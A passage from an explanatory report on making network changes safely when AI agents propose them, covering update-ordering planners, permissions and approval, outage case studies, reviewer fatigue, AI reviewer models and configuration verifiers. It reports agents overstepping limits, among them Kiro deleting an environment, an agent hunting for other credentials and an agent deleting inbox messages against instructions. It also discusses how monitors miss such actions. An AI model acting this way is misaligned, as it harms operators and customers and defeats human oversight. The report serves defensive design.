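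The proof covers paths but not the load on links, so traffic following the old rules and traffic following the new ones could together briefly overload a link that neither configuration would overload alone. Devices also need room for both sets of rules. The bigger obstacle is that the method was designed for networks in which a central program sets the forwarding rules directly, whereas in most networks routers compute their own routes with protocols such as OSPF and BGP.

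### Searching for a safe order

For those networks, researchers have built planners that search for a safe order. *Snowcap* (Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever, 2021) first measured how often a poor order causes trouble. It simulated a common change in how routers inside one organisation share BGP routes, from every router exchanging routes with every other to a central router passing them on. The simulations covered 10,000 orders for each of ten versions of 80 networks. In half of the networks, a random order caused loops or lost traffic at least 85% of the time. Adding all the new connections before removing any old ones, as engineers usually advise, was much safer but still caused faults in a quarter of the networks.

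The planner Snowcap takes the old and new configurations and a list of requirements that must hold throughout the update. It adds one command at a time and simulates the result. If every remaining command would break a requirement, it looks for the smallest group of commands that causes the failure, works out a safe order for that group, and then treats the group as a single step. Ten commands have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so grouping them greatly reduces the search. Snowcap typically finds a plan within seconds.

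Simulating the protocols together matters because an update order that is safe for one may be unsafe for another. According to the *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016), methods that guarantee a safe change to an internal routing protocol can still cause temporary loops when that protocol interacts with BGP.

Snowcap waits after each command until the routers have agreed on new routes. During this wait, it can guarantee that traffic follows required paths, such as through a firewall, but not that every packet arrives. In *The Effects of iBGP Convergence*, Schmid, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured how much traffic a network can lose while its routers are agreeing on new routes. They connected 11 real routers in the layout of an American research network and used another to represent an outside network. When they changed a rule on the outside router to "deny",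 it withdrew its routes, and the others had to switch to a backup. The median interruption was 45 milliseconds when the change affected one prefix and 216 seconds when it affected a million.

An AI agent that tested connections a minute after a larger change could wrongly conclude that the change had failed. If it then reversed the change, the routers would have to recompute their routes again.

Ensuring that all routers know the backup route in advance can shorten some interruptions but lengthen others. Schmid and colleagues found that this precaution made interruptions about half as long when the original route was withdrawn. But when the original route only became less attractive, it raised the median interruption at one router from zero to 169 milliseconds, because the border router switched to the backup sooner and then rejected packets from a neighbour that had not yet switched.

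Chameleon, a later planner from the same group at ETH Zürich, also controls what happens between the old and new states. Tibor Schneider's *Taming the Transient While Reconfiguring BGP*, published by the Internet Society, explains it with five routers whose traffic must move from an exit on the left to one on the right. At first, only the rightmost router knows the new route. Chameleon makes that router prefer the new route, so that it announces the route to the others while they keep using the old exit. It then switches the others one by one from right to left, as in the three-router example, using temporary settings to hold each intermediate state. Before each command, it waits for the necessary routes to arrive. Schneider writes that it can complete large changes within minutes without losing packets.

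AI-written repairs also need to be applied in a safe order. Cornetto and its follow-up scored only the final configuration, so a repair could get a full score and still cause a loop while its edits were being applied. An operator could have an AI agent write the final configuration and a planner put the edits in order. The planner would need a list of the connections that still work, since it cannot protect those the fault has already broken. In a severe outage, the operator might accept a few seconds of extra packet loss to avoid waiting minutes for a perfectly safe sequence.

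## Permissions and human approval

A router accepts any command that the sending account has permission to run, whether a person or an AI agent is using the account. An operator therefore controls an agent by limiting its permissions and by requiring people or programs to approve commands before they run. Both kinds of control have failed in large outages that did not involve AI agents. Recent experiments also suggest that people often miss a dangerous action among many routine ones.

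### How an agent gets the power to change a network

The operator first chooses which account the agent uses. If the agent has its own account, the operator can give it fewer rights than an engineer has, and the logs show which changes it made. If it borrows an engineer's account, it can do whatever that engineer can do, and its changes appear in the logs under the engineer's name. Borrowing an account is easier because the engineer is often already logged in.

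A separate account limits an agent only if the agent cannot find other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of cases in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went further than users intended. The agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. An agent that did this on a network might find an administrator's password in an old script.

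The account's rights determine what the agent can read and change. An operator might let an agent read the configurations of all three routers in the branch office example but edit only the access lists on R2. The operator can also give the agent a fixed set of actions, as HPE does with Marvis, or let it write its own commands, as Microsoft does with Azure SRE Agent.

When an agent writes its own commands, a permission can be much broader than it looks. Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, about half of the tool's active command-line users had done so, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so in practice it could do almost anything. Similarly, permission to load a configuration file onto a router covers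 every change the file could contain.

The operator decides whether a person must approve each action, only certain classes of action, or none. Software outside the agent has to enforce this decision, so that the equipment rejects unapproved commands even if the agent fails to follow its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

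### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment in this sense is usually the set of servers, settings and other resources that a system runs on.

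The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the article and includes Amazon's full reply.

Amazon published a rebuttal. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said that the problem came from a misconfigured role, meaning a named set of permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. The two accounts compare as follows:

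| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI tools were involved, but this was a coincidence |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
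| Cause | Engineers let an AI tool act without intervention | User error |
| Second outage | Another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in one | None affected AWS |

On the last point, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is consistent with the report that nobody had to review this change. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose the deletion.

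The Financial Times' sources and Amazon disagree mostly about what counts as a cause. The sources attribute the interruption to Kiro's decision to make the deletion, while Amazon attributes it to a missing safeguard that would have prevented it. Both can be causes, since the interruption would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair or if the role had forbidden the deletion. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. Amazon's explanation supports narrower roles and a second reviewer, which would also protect against human mistakes. The sources' explanation also raises the question of whether an agent should choose destructive repairs at all.

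Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have done so to fix the same problem. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish error rates for comparison. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Neither account establishes whether an engineer approved the deletion, which would be a failure of review, or had turned off the authorisation requests, which would be a decision to work without review.

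A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon blamed the one incident involving AI on an engineer who acted on inaccurate information. If an AI tool supplied that information, then a tool without permission to make changes can still contribute to an outage when someone with that permission acts on its output.

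Cost Explorer is a cloud service, but the same combination can arise on a network. An agent that uses an engineer's account, writes its own commands and needs no second approval could erase R2's configuration instead of correcting line 10. The consequences could be worse than in the cloud, where engineers can often rebuild an environment from a stored description, because a router that loses its configuration may also lose the connection needed to restore it.

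### Skipped reviews before AI agents

People have skipped reviews with far worse results. On 22 February 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States for at least 12 hours. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), investigated and published its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). According to the report, an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network at 2:42 a.m., during routine maintenance. Other equipment passed the error on, and an automatic protection system then disconnected every device from the network. The outage began three minutes after the change. It blocked more than 92 million voice calls, and over 25,000 calls to emergency services failed.

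AT&T's procedures required peer review, but nobody had reviewed this configuration. One employee made the error and another loaded the change, and neither checked that a review had taken place. The FCC concluded that AT&T relied on staff to follow the procedure and lacked adequate controls to ensure that they did. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete.

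The FCC wrote that adequate peer review should have stopped the change, although a reviewer might also have missed the error. It found several other failures, including inadequate testing in the laboratory and after installation. It also concluded that proper controls on the neighbouring equipment would have prevented the outage despite the faulty configuration. Reversing the change took nearly two hours, and the rest of the delay in restoring service came largely from millions of phones trying to reconnect at once. The FCC later wrote in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) that missing peer or management reviews had contributed to other recent outages.

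In July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, made a dangerous network change that its review process had classed as needing little review. The company was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. While cleaning up the configurations of the distribution routers, which connect customers' local networks to the core, staff deleted a policy filter that had limited which BGP routes these routers copied into OSPF. Without the filter, the distribution routers flooded the core routers with routes, and the core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

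Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, explains how the change got through Rogers' approval process. Rogers rated the first change in the upgrade "High" risk and later ones "Medium". Its rating algorithm took earlier successes into account, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "Low", so staff did not have to seek higher approval or test the change in a laboratory. People wrote and applied the change, and the algorithm only rated its risk.

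The earlier successes showed that the team could carry out those phases, but they were little evidence that deleting this filter was safe, because no earlier phase had done that. Google's gradual rollout of its quota check had the same weakness. Rogers's new algorithm would have rated the filter's deletion "High" risk. Xona Partners found that Rogers also lacked other safeguards, such as a limit on how many routes a core router would accept. Rogers had made several changes that night, so engineers struggled to decide which one to reverse and took about 14 hours to find the cause.

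Operators could repeat Rogers' mistake if they follow Microsoft's suggestion to give an AI agent more freedom after a few weeks of good proposals. An agent that gets one fix in 20 wrong still has about a 5% chance of proposing 60 correct fixes in a row (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The calculation also assumes that future faults will resemble past ones. Sixty correct edits to branch access lists would reveal little about how the agent would handle a filter on a core router.

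### How well people review an agent's actions

Careful review takes more time than many operators have. Suppose AI agents propose 200 configuration changes a day and a proper review takes 10 minutes:

```
200 changes × 10 minutes = 2,000 minutes ≈ 33 hours
```

Reviewing 200 changes at ten minutes each would occupy more than four engineers for a full eight-hour shift. One engineer working alone, without breaks, would have 2.4 minutes for each change. Faults also tend to come in bursts. If 30 proposals arrive within an hour, they need five hours of review, and customers may be waiting for the repairs.

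People who face many permission requests approve nearly all of them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. They may have more opinions about a plan than about a single command, or read it more carefully.

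Anthropic tested how well people review an agent's requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures may exaggerate how badly engineers would do on a live network. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no systems of their own to protect. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic reviewer. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers worked under the same conditions throughout.

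People did better in Yan's experiment, which simulated a day with a personal assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60% of the time. They had far fewer requests to handle than the testers in long coding sessions, and each request came with a plain-language description. Even so, they spent only about eight seconds on each action. None of them worked in the software industry.

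Software practitioners describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People may overstate how careful they are, so these answers are weaker evidence than the experiments.

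Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and files, attributes part of the problem in 105 cases to user review. In 80 of those cases, users had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the request had not given the user enough information to judge it.

Reviewers may also rely too much on an agent's explanation. If an agent reports that line 10 of R2's list blocks the branch by mistake, the reviewer has to decide whether it is a mistake after already seeing the agent's answer. In the Cornetto follow-up, agents with tools often diagnosed faults that did not exist, so a confident explanation is a poor reason to approve a change. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which teams accepted partly AI-written code changes faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than changes written only by people.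 The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, or reviewers may have examined them less closely.

None of these studies tested network engineers on network changes. Engineers who know their network may well notice more, but they would face the same repetition and, in an outage, more pressure to approve.

### Making approval more useful

An operator can save reviewers' time by requiring approval only for riskier classes of change. If 20 of the 200 daily changes need a full review, the work falls from 33 hours to a little over three. This helps only if the classes reflect what a change could affect. Rogers' algorithm placed a dangerous change in the lowest class, and the length of an edit is no better a guide. A sounder rule might require approval for any edit to a BGP filter or a core router, regardless of the agent's past performance.

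Permission rules also need to allow or forbid actions outright, rather than refer most of them back to a person. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people set a rule for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The system therefore sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. The experiment compared whole systems, so it cannot show why the approval rate was higher. For a network operator, a firm ban on deleting core filters would be more dependable than a rule to ask each time.

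Software that sorts actions into classes can make mistakes too. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to classify tools from their descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each class of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered.

For destructive actions, an operator can require two people to approve. Amazon and AT&T strengthened peer review after their outages. The benefit depends on how good each reviewer is. If two people each catch 60% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If each catches only 13.6%, both will miss about 75%. They will miss more if each assumes the other has read the change carefully. A second reviewer also doubles the work, so this is practical only for a small class of changes, such as erasing a configuration or removing a filter from many routers.

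Approval requests could also show reviewers what a change would do, not only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a request to run an installation script called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. For a network change, the request could list the affected routers and customers and the results of any automated checks. "This change lets any computer reach the branch's payment system" is easier to judge than an edited line in an access list.

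Clear descriptions are not enough, though. Yan's participants saw plain-language descriptions and still approved about 40% of the unrequested actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the danger may also lie outside the action being reviewed. Suppose an agent asks to move traffic from link A to link B, and an hour later asks to restart the router at the end of link B. Each request looks reasonable alone, but the restart now cuts off everyone whose traffic moved. A useful request would also show the reviewer the earlier change.

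### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second AI model can review every action without getting tired. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses such a model, but lets read-only actions and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model examines the action again with more careful reasoning. When an action is blocked, the agent has to find another way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session the system escalates to a person.

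The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve something. Human reviewers could similarly examine a network change before reading the agent's diagnosis. Without the results, however, the reviewing model cannot tell whether the agent found a device's name in the network's records or invented it.

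Anthropic reports that this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, if a network needed 200 good changes a day, the reviewer would block fewer than one of them on average. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

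A model that reviews network changes would need to check more than whether the engineer consented. If an engineer tells an agent to restore the branch's connection, deleting R2's whole access list would do that and might seem to be within the request. The reviewing model would need information about which traffic the list was meant to block in order to object. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Cloudflare requires an additional manual review when its AI code checks find a possible breach of the rules.

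Adding a second reviewer helps most when it catches what the other one misses. Anthropic's figures make it possible to check this for its model and the human testers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the model allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the model's, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. More attentive reviewers might raise it much more.

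An AI reviewer's usefulness depends mainly on how often it misses the mistakes of the particular agent it checks. If the agent gets 10 of its 200 daily changes wrong, a reviewer that misses 11% of those mistakes lets through about one a day. If both models get the same kind of access rule wrong, the reviewer might miss half of the mistakes and let through five. This is more likely when the same model does both jobs, but a model from another company may still make some of the same errors.

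An operator can measure the overlap by giving the reviewer the agent's past mistakes without saying that they were mistakes. The choice of examples may affect the result. In Anthropic's two tests, the reviewer missed 11% of planted commands and 17% of cases where the agent itself had overstepped. There were only 52 of those cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

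## Checking a change before it is applied

A reviewer who reads a command has to work out what it would do to traffic. Software can compute or test much of this before the command reaches a router. The simplest checks analyze only the text of a change and take seconds. Those that need the most computing power run a copy of the network on many servers, so it makes sense to catch obvious mistakes with the simpler checks first.

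### Syntax and fixed rules

A syntax check tests whether a router can parse a command. It catches a misspelled keyword or a missing address, but not a well-formed command that does the wrong thing. For example, it accepts either "permit" or "deny" in line 10 of R2's list.

Fixed rules forbid particular results, whatever the reason for the change. An operator might ban any change that deletes the last route to a site, or any task that withdraws more than 50 prefixes. The 50-prefix limit would have stopped Cloudflare's clean-up task within minutes.

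Other rules check for contradictions within the configurations. Batfish, a widely used open-source network verifier, can check that every filter a router refers to is defined, that no two devices share an address and that both ends of a BGP session agree. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) points out that such checks also make errors easier to find. A message that names a missing filter saves someone from having to trace a lost packet back to it.

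Most of these rules examine one or two devices at a time. For example, a rule that protects the last route to a branch would not stop an access list from dropping all traffic on that route.

### How a verifier computes the effect of a change

Suppose that guests at the head office use addresses beginning with 10.1.50, and that the branch has payment terminals with addresses beginning with 10.3.9. The company keeps them apart with an extra line at the top of R2's list:

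```
 5 deny ip 10.1.50.0 0.0.0.255 10.3.9.0 0.0.0.255
```

The link between R1 and R2 becomes congested. A spare link runs directly from R1 to R3, but OSPF does not use it. An AI agent proposes to send the branch's traffic that way by adding one line to R1, in which the last number is R3's address on the spare link:

```
ip route 10.3.0.0 255.255.0.0 192.168.13.2
```

The line passes the syntax check. It also passes the fixed rules, since it deletes nothing and refers to an address that exists. Batfish would then test it in four steps:

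1. **Parse the configurations.** Batfish translates every router's settings, including the new line, into one common format.
2. **Compute the routes.** It simulates how the routers exchange routes until their tables stop changing. R1 now has two routes to the branch, one from OSPF through R2 and the new fixed one through R3. Cisco routers normally prefer a fixed route, so R1 uses the spare link.
3. **Build the forwarding graph.** This is a map of the routers and access lists, joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a label for the packets that can travel along it. Packets for the branch used to follow the arrow from R1 to R2, but they now follow the one from R1 to R3.
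4. **Test the requirements.** Batfish places a set of packets at the starting point and follows the arrows, removing the packets that each arrow does not admit.

The results for three requirements would be:

| Requirement | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the head office can reach the branch (reachability) | Met | Met |
| Guests cannot reach the payment terminals (isolation) | Met, because line 5 drops their packets | Broken |
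| Guest traffic to the branch passes through R2, which filters it (passage through a firewall) | Met | Broken |

Batfish would also return an example of the failure, such as a packet from 10.1.50.7 that reaches 10.3.9.4 without crossing R2. If the agent had only tested a connection from a staff computer, the test would have succeeded, and the agent could have reported the repair as finished.

This example has 65,536 pairs of guest and terminal addresses, even before counting the different types of traffic. Batfish avoids testing them one by one by describing each set of packets with a logical formula about the bits in a packet's header, and it combines the formulas as it follows the arrows. It also adds a marker that records whether a packet has passed through R2. Headers stay the same size however large the network is, which helps Batfish analyse thousands of devices within minutes.

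The agent could correct the isolation fault by copying line 5 to R1's end of the spare link. Guest traffic would still bypass R2, so someone would have to decide whether the third requirement still mattered.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

The verifier caught this fault because the company had written down that guests must not reach the terminals. Many companies have no written list of such requirements, but they can still compute how traffic would flow before and after a change and examine the differences. Here, the comparison would show that R2 drops guests' packets to the terminals before the change and that those packets would arrive after it. An engineer could recognise the danger even if nobody had written down the requirement.

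On a large network, the list of differences can be too long to read. In *Relational Network Verification* (2024), Xu, Yuan and colleagues studied a cloud provider's global backbone with more than a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic. One change could alter the paths of more than 10,000 classes, but an experienced engineer could check only tens of them a day.

Engineers on that backbone needed four attempts over three weeks to stop one group of traffic from crossing a particular region. Their first plan had no effect because routers managed by another team gave the old path a higher preference. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error diverted other traffic as well. After correcting the error in the third plan, the engineers noticed that the traffic was returning to the region further along its path because of an old mistake in the link costs. They had missed this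 problem in the second plan because there were so many other differences.

Xu and colleagues built a tool, Rela, that lets an engineer state what should change and require everything else to stay the same, and it reports only departures from that description. About ten lines were enough to describe the change above, which moved more than 100,000 traffic flows. Unlike a full list of requirements, which grows with the network, this kind of description grows only with the change. On seven months of complex, high-risk changes, Rela finished 80% of its checks within 20 minutes.

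Repairs are harder to check because the network is already broken before the change. If a fault has cut off two branches and people have noticed only one, a rule that "everything else stays the same" would treat the second failure as correct. The operator could compare the repaired network with a copy from before the fault, but that comparison would also list every legitimate change made since. Comparing it with both the broken network and the earlier copy would give the operator the most information.

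### Trying the change on a copy of the network

A verifier uses a model of how routers behave, while an emulated network runs the manufacturers' real router software on ordinary servers. Both can be part of a digital twin, a software copy of a network on which operators can try a change. Operators usually keep the twin current with data from the live network.

Real software sometimes behaves in ways that nobody would think to put in a model. At ByteDance, an engineer switched off a group of BGP neighbours to move traffic away from a switch, then switched them on again. This should have restored the original configuration, but the switch's software had deleted the lines that tied the neighbours to the group's routing policy and did not put them back. Traffic then concentrated on one link, causing severe congestion.

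Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Crescent* that changes caused about a third of ByteDance's network incidents over three years, and that 30% of these incidents involved manufacturer-specific behaviour. ByteDance built the Crescent emulator to catch such problems and has required it for critical changes since mid-2022. Incidents per thousand changes have fallen, although other improvements may have contributed.

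Each emulated device needs between 1 and 16 gigabytes of memory, so ByteDance emulates less than 2% of its equipment. It emulates every core device but only a sample of the more uniform devices inside data centres. Core devices accounted for over 90% of the incidents caused by changes.

An emulator shows how a change behaves under only one set of working links and outside routes at a time, while some verifiers can check every combination of link failures at once. Emulated routers are also too slow to carry realistic traffic. *Agentic AI and NetDevOps* (Carofiglio, 2025) cites a limit of 1.6 megabits per second in the documentation for Cisco's emulator, far below home broadband speeds.

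Some outages have causes that would not appear in a software copy of the network. When Microsoft built its CrystalNet emulator, it examined two years of its own outages. Software bugs, configuration errors and human mistakes, which the emulator could cover, caused 69% of them, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017). Hardware failures, such as cut cables, caused another 29%.

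### Results at Alibaba and Swisscom

Alibaba Cloud has one of the longest records of routinely checking network changes before applying them. Its verifier, Hoyan, has been in use since 2018 on a global network that now has more than 2,000 routers. In *New Evolution of Hoyan*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that engineers submit high-risk changes through a website, while ordinary automation submits low-risk changes directly and accounts for hundreds of checks a week. Yuan and colleagues do not describe AI agents making these changes.

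Hoyan detects tens of risky changes a year. In 2024, 37.5% of them contained incorrect commands and 34.4% had a flawed plan. A further 15.6% would have exposed old errors on routers that nobody intended to touch. In one case, a reviewer who read only the planned change could not have seen the error. Engineers had earlier prepared two routers for a move to a new network but left a rule off one of them. The omission had no effect at the time, but the planned change would have sent that router's traffic on a detour and overloaded a link.

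Another engineer wanted to move some IPv6 traffic, which uses the newer, longer internet addresses, to a different provider. The engineer typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". On that manufacturer's routers, the command was valid but selected every IPv6 route. Hoyan confirmed that the intended traffic would move, but its separate traffic load calculation predicted overloaded links. The engineer then added a requirement that all other routes stay the same, and Hoyan found the unintended changes.

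Alibaba reports that misconfiguration once caused 56% of its network incidents and now causes 5%. These shares also depend on how many incidents had other causes. If that number had stayed constant, incidents caused by misconfiguration would have fallen by about 96%. The remaining misconfiguration incidents involve settings that Hoyan does not cover, such as the largest packet a link accepts.

Microsoft checks forwarding tables on a similar scale. One of its tools covers all its data centres and runs more than five billion logical queries a day, according to Microsoft's *Network verification*.

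The Swiss operator Swisscom and Cisco have tested using AI agents to run the checks. Swisscom had suffered an outage after a routine routing change passed tests in a physical laboratory. The change left out a metric, a number routers use to compare routes, and packets began to loop. In a four-month trial, the companies built a digital twin and tried the same change on it.

*Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents checked a configuration change that an engineer had requested in plain language. One agent estimated which devices and services the change could affect, and another wrote tests for those risks. A third added the proposed configuration to a copy of the latest network snapshot and ran the tests using a verifier. The system reported a failure. The configuration was then corrected using the test report, and a second run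 passed.

The companies that built the system also reported the result, and they designed the trial around a failure whose cause they already knew. Finding an unknown fault among hundreds of harmless changes is much harder. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), also written by Cisco and Swisscom employees, gives broader results for a system of this design. The system detected 100% of the errors in a set of artificial changes and past incidents, and each validation took six to seven minutes. A person still makes the final decision to apply a change.

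The agents in these systems choose the tests, so they can overlook a risk, as Swisscom's laboratory staff did. The verifier's results are then correct for the chosen tests but don't cover that risk.

### What the checks miss

Missing requirements also cause problems for experienced teams. One Alibaba engineer correctly described what a change should do but forgot to require that everything else stay the same. The change passed Hoyan's checks but altered other routes and had to be reversed. Alibaba now adds that requirement by default.

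Even a written requirement can be ambiguous. "The head office should reach the branch" could mean that every computer in one must reach every computer in the other, or only that some connection must work. Brown and colleagues found that engineers misused queries because of such ambiguities. A verifier can also report many violations that do not matter, such as those involving packets with forged addresses, which can make a serious one hard to notice.

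Verifiers also lag behind network equipment in the features they support. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that they lacked features the operators' networks relied on. Protogeros and colleagues had AI coding agents add three such features to a small verifier, for $19 to $42 each. After each edit, the system compared the verifier's answers with those of a trusted reference and sent the agent any disagreements.

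The six runs that used Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 ended in full agreement with the reference on several hundred tests, while runs with a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, failed on all three features. Full agreement does not prove correctness, because an untested configuration may still give a wrong answer. For two of the features, the reference was Batfish, not real router software, so the agents could have copied Batfish's errors.

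Batfish has had such errors. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann et al., 2021) generated configurations that combined commands in different ways and compared the results of three analysis tools, including Batfish, with those of real router software. It found 62 bugs, 59 of which the developers confirmed. Most of the bugs produced no warning, so a tool could approve a broken network.

In one example, a company wants to isolate a zone of critical systems, but someone has forgotten the filter on another zone's router. That router also has an old command that discards packets for a large range of addresses, but only if the router has a BGP route within that range. It has no such route, so the packets get through. Batfish treated the command as active because it found a route of another kind, so it wrongly reported the critical zone as isolated. Batfish's developers now compare it with recorded router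 behaviour every day. Brown and colleagues say that this has greatly reduced such errors but cannot guarantee that none remain.

A basic verifier can miss performance faults because it checks whether packets have a path to the branch, not whether that path has enough capacity. Hoyan can predict overloads only because Alibaba added a traffic simulation, which needs accurate measurements. A check of the final configuration can also miss unsafe states that exist only while devices are being updated.

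Finally, a change can pass every test on a copy of the network and still fail on the real equipment because the copy is wrong. Alibaba compares Hoyan's predictions with the live network every day. Of the problems it identified over six months in 2022 and 2023, 54% came from monitoring data with missing routes, an incorrect network map or wrong traffic volumes.

### How many bad changes get through

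A modest error rate matters when a network changes often. Suppose an operator makes 2,000 changes a month and 2% of them are harmful:

```
harmful changes:             2,000 × 0.02 = 40
missed by a check that
  catches 90% of them:          40 × 0.10 = 4
missed by a check that
  catches 50% of them:          40 × 0.50 = 20
```

If AI agents raised the total to 10,000 changes a month and the same share were harmful, the 90% check would miss 20 harmful changes. The operator would be no better off than with the 50% check and the original number of changes.

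A second check that caught half of the remaining faults would reduce four misses to two. The benefit shrinks if both checks share a weakness, such as incomplete requirements or an outdated copy of the network.

If the 90% check also wrongly flagged 5% of the 1,960 harmless changes, it would raise 98 false alarms alongside 36 real ones. Engineers might start to dismiss alarms if nearly three in four were false.

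These rates are only illustrations. Operators cannot easily measure their own rates, because they learn about a missed fault only when it causes trouble that someone notices.

### Keeping the check outside the agent's control

Access to a verifier helps an agent avoid mistakes. In an experiment by Asadli and colleagues, it cut GPT-5 mini's regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%. But the agent chose when to run the verifier and could run out of steps before checking its latest edits. A live network therefore needs a separate check that every change must pass.

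Bilal and colleagues describe VeriFlow, a research system that sits between the program controlling a network and the network's devices and blocks unsafe rules. An operator could apply the same principle to an AI agent by giving it no login to the routers. The agent would submit its change to a separate program, which would apply it only if it passed the checks. The agent must also be unable to edit the requirements being checked, or it could make a bad change pass by deleting the requirement it broke.

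Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If a check misses 10% of harmful changes and an agent submits five different harmful versions of a repair, the chance that at least one passes is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5), assuming the results are independent. The operator can limit the number of attempts or hide some tests from the agent.

The separate program must also test the exact commands it will send to each router, in the same order. When ByteDance's engineer switched a group off and on again, a check that compared only the intended configurations at the start and end would have found no difference. Once the commands pass, the program can store a fingerprint of them, a short code computed from their text that would almost certainly change if any character changed. It can then refuse to apply commands with a different fingerprint.

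The network may also change after the check but before the new configuration is applied, as happened in October 2025 when an AWS program relied on an outdated check. A network with 2,000 changes a month gets one every 22 minutes on average. If they arrive at random around the clock, there is about a 60% chance that at least one other change will take effect during a 20-minute check. A program that applies changes therefore needs to repeat the check if a relevant part of the network has changed, or hold back other changes to that part until the first is in place.

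## Staged rollout and automatic stops

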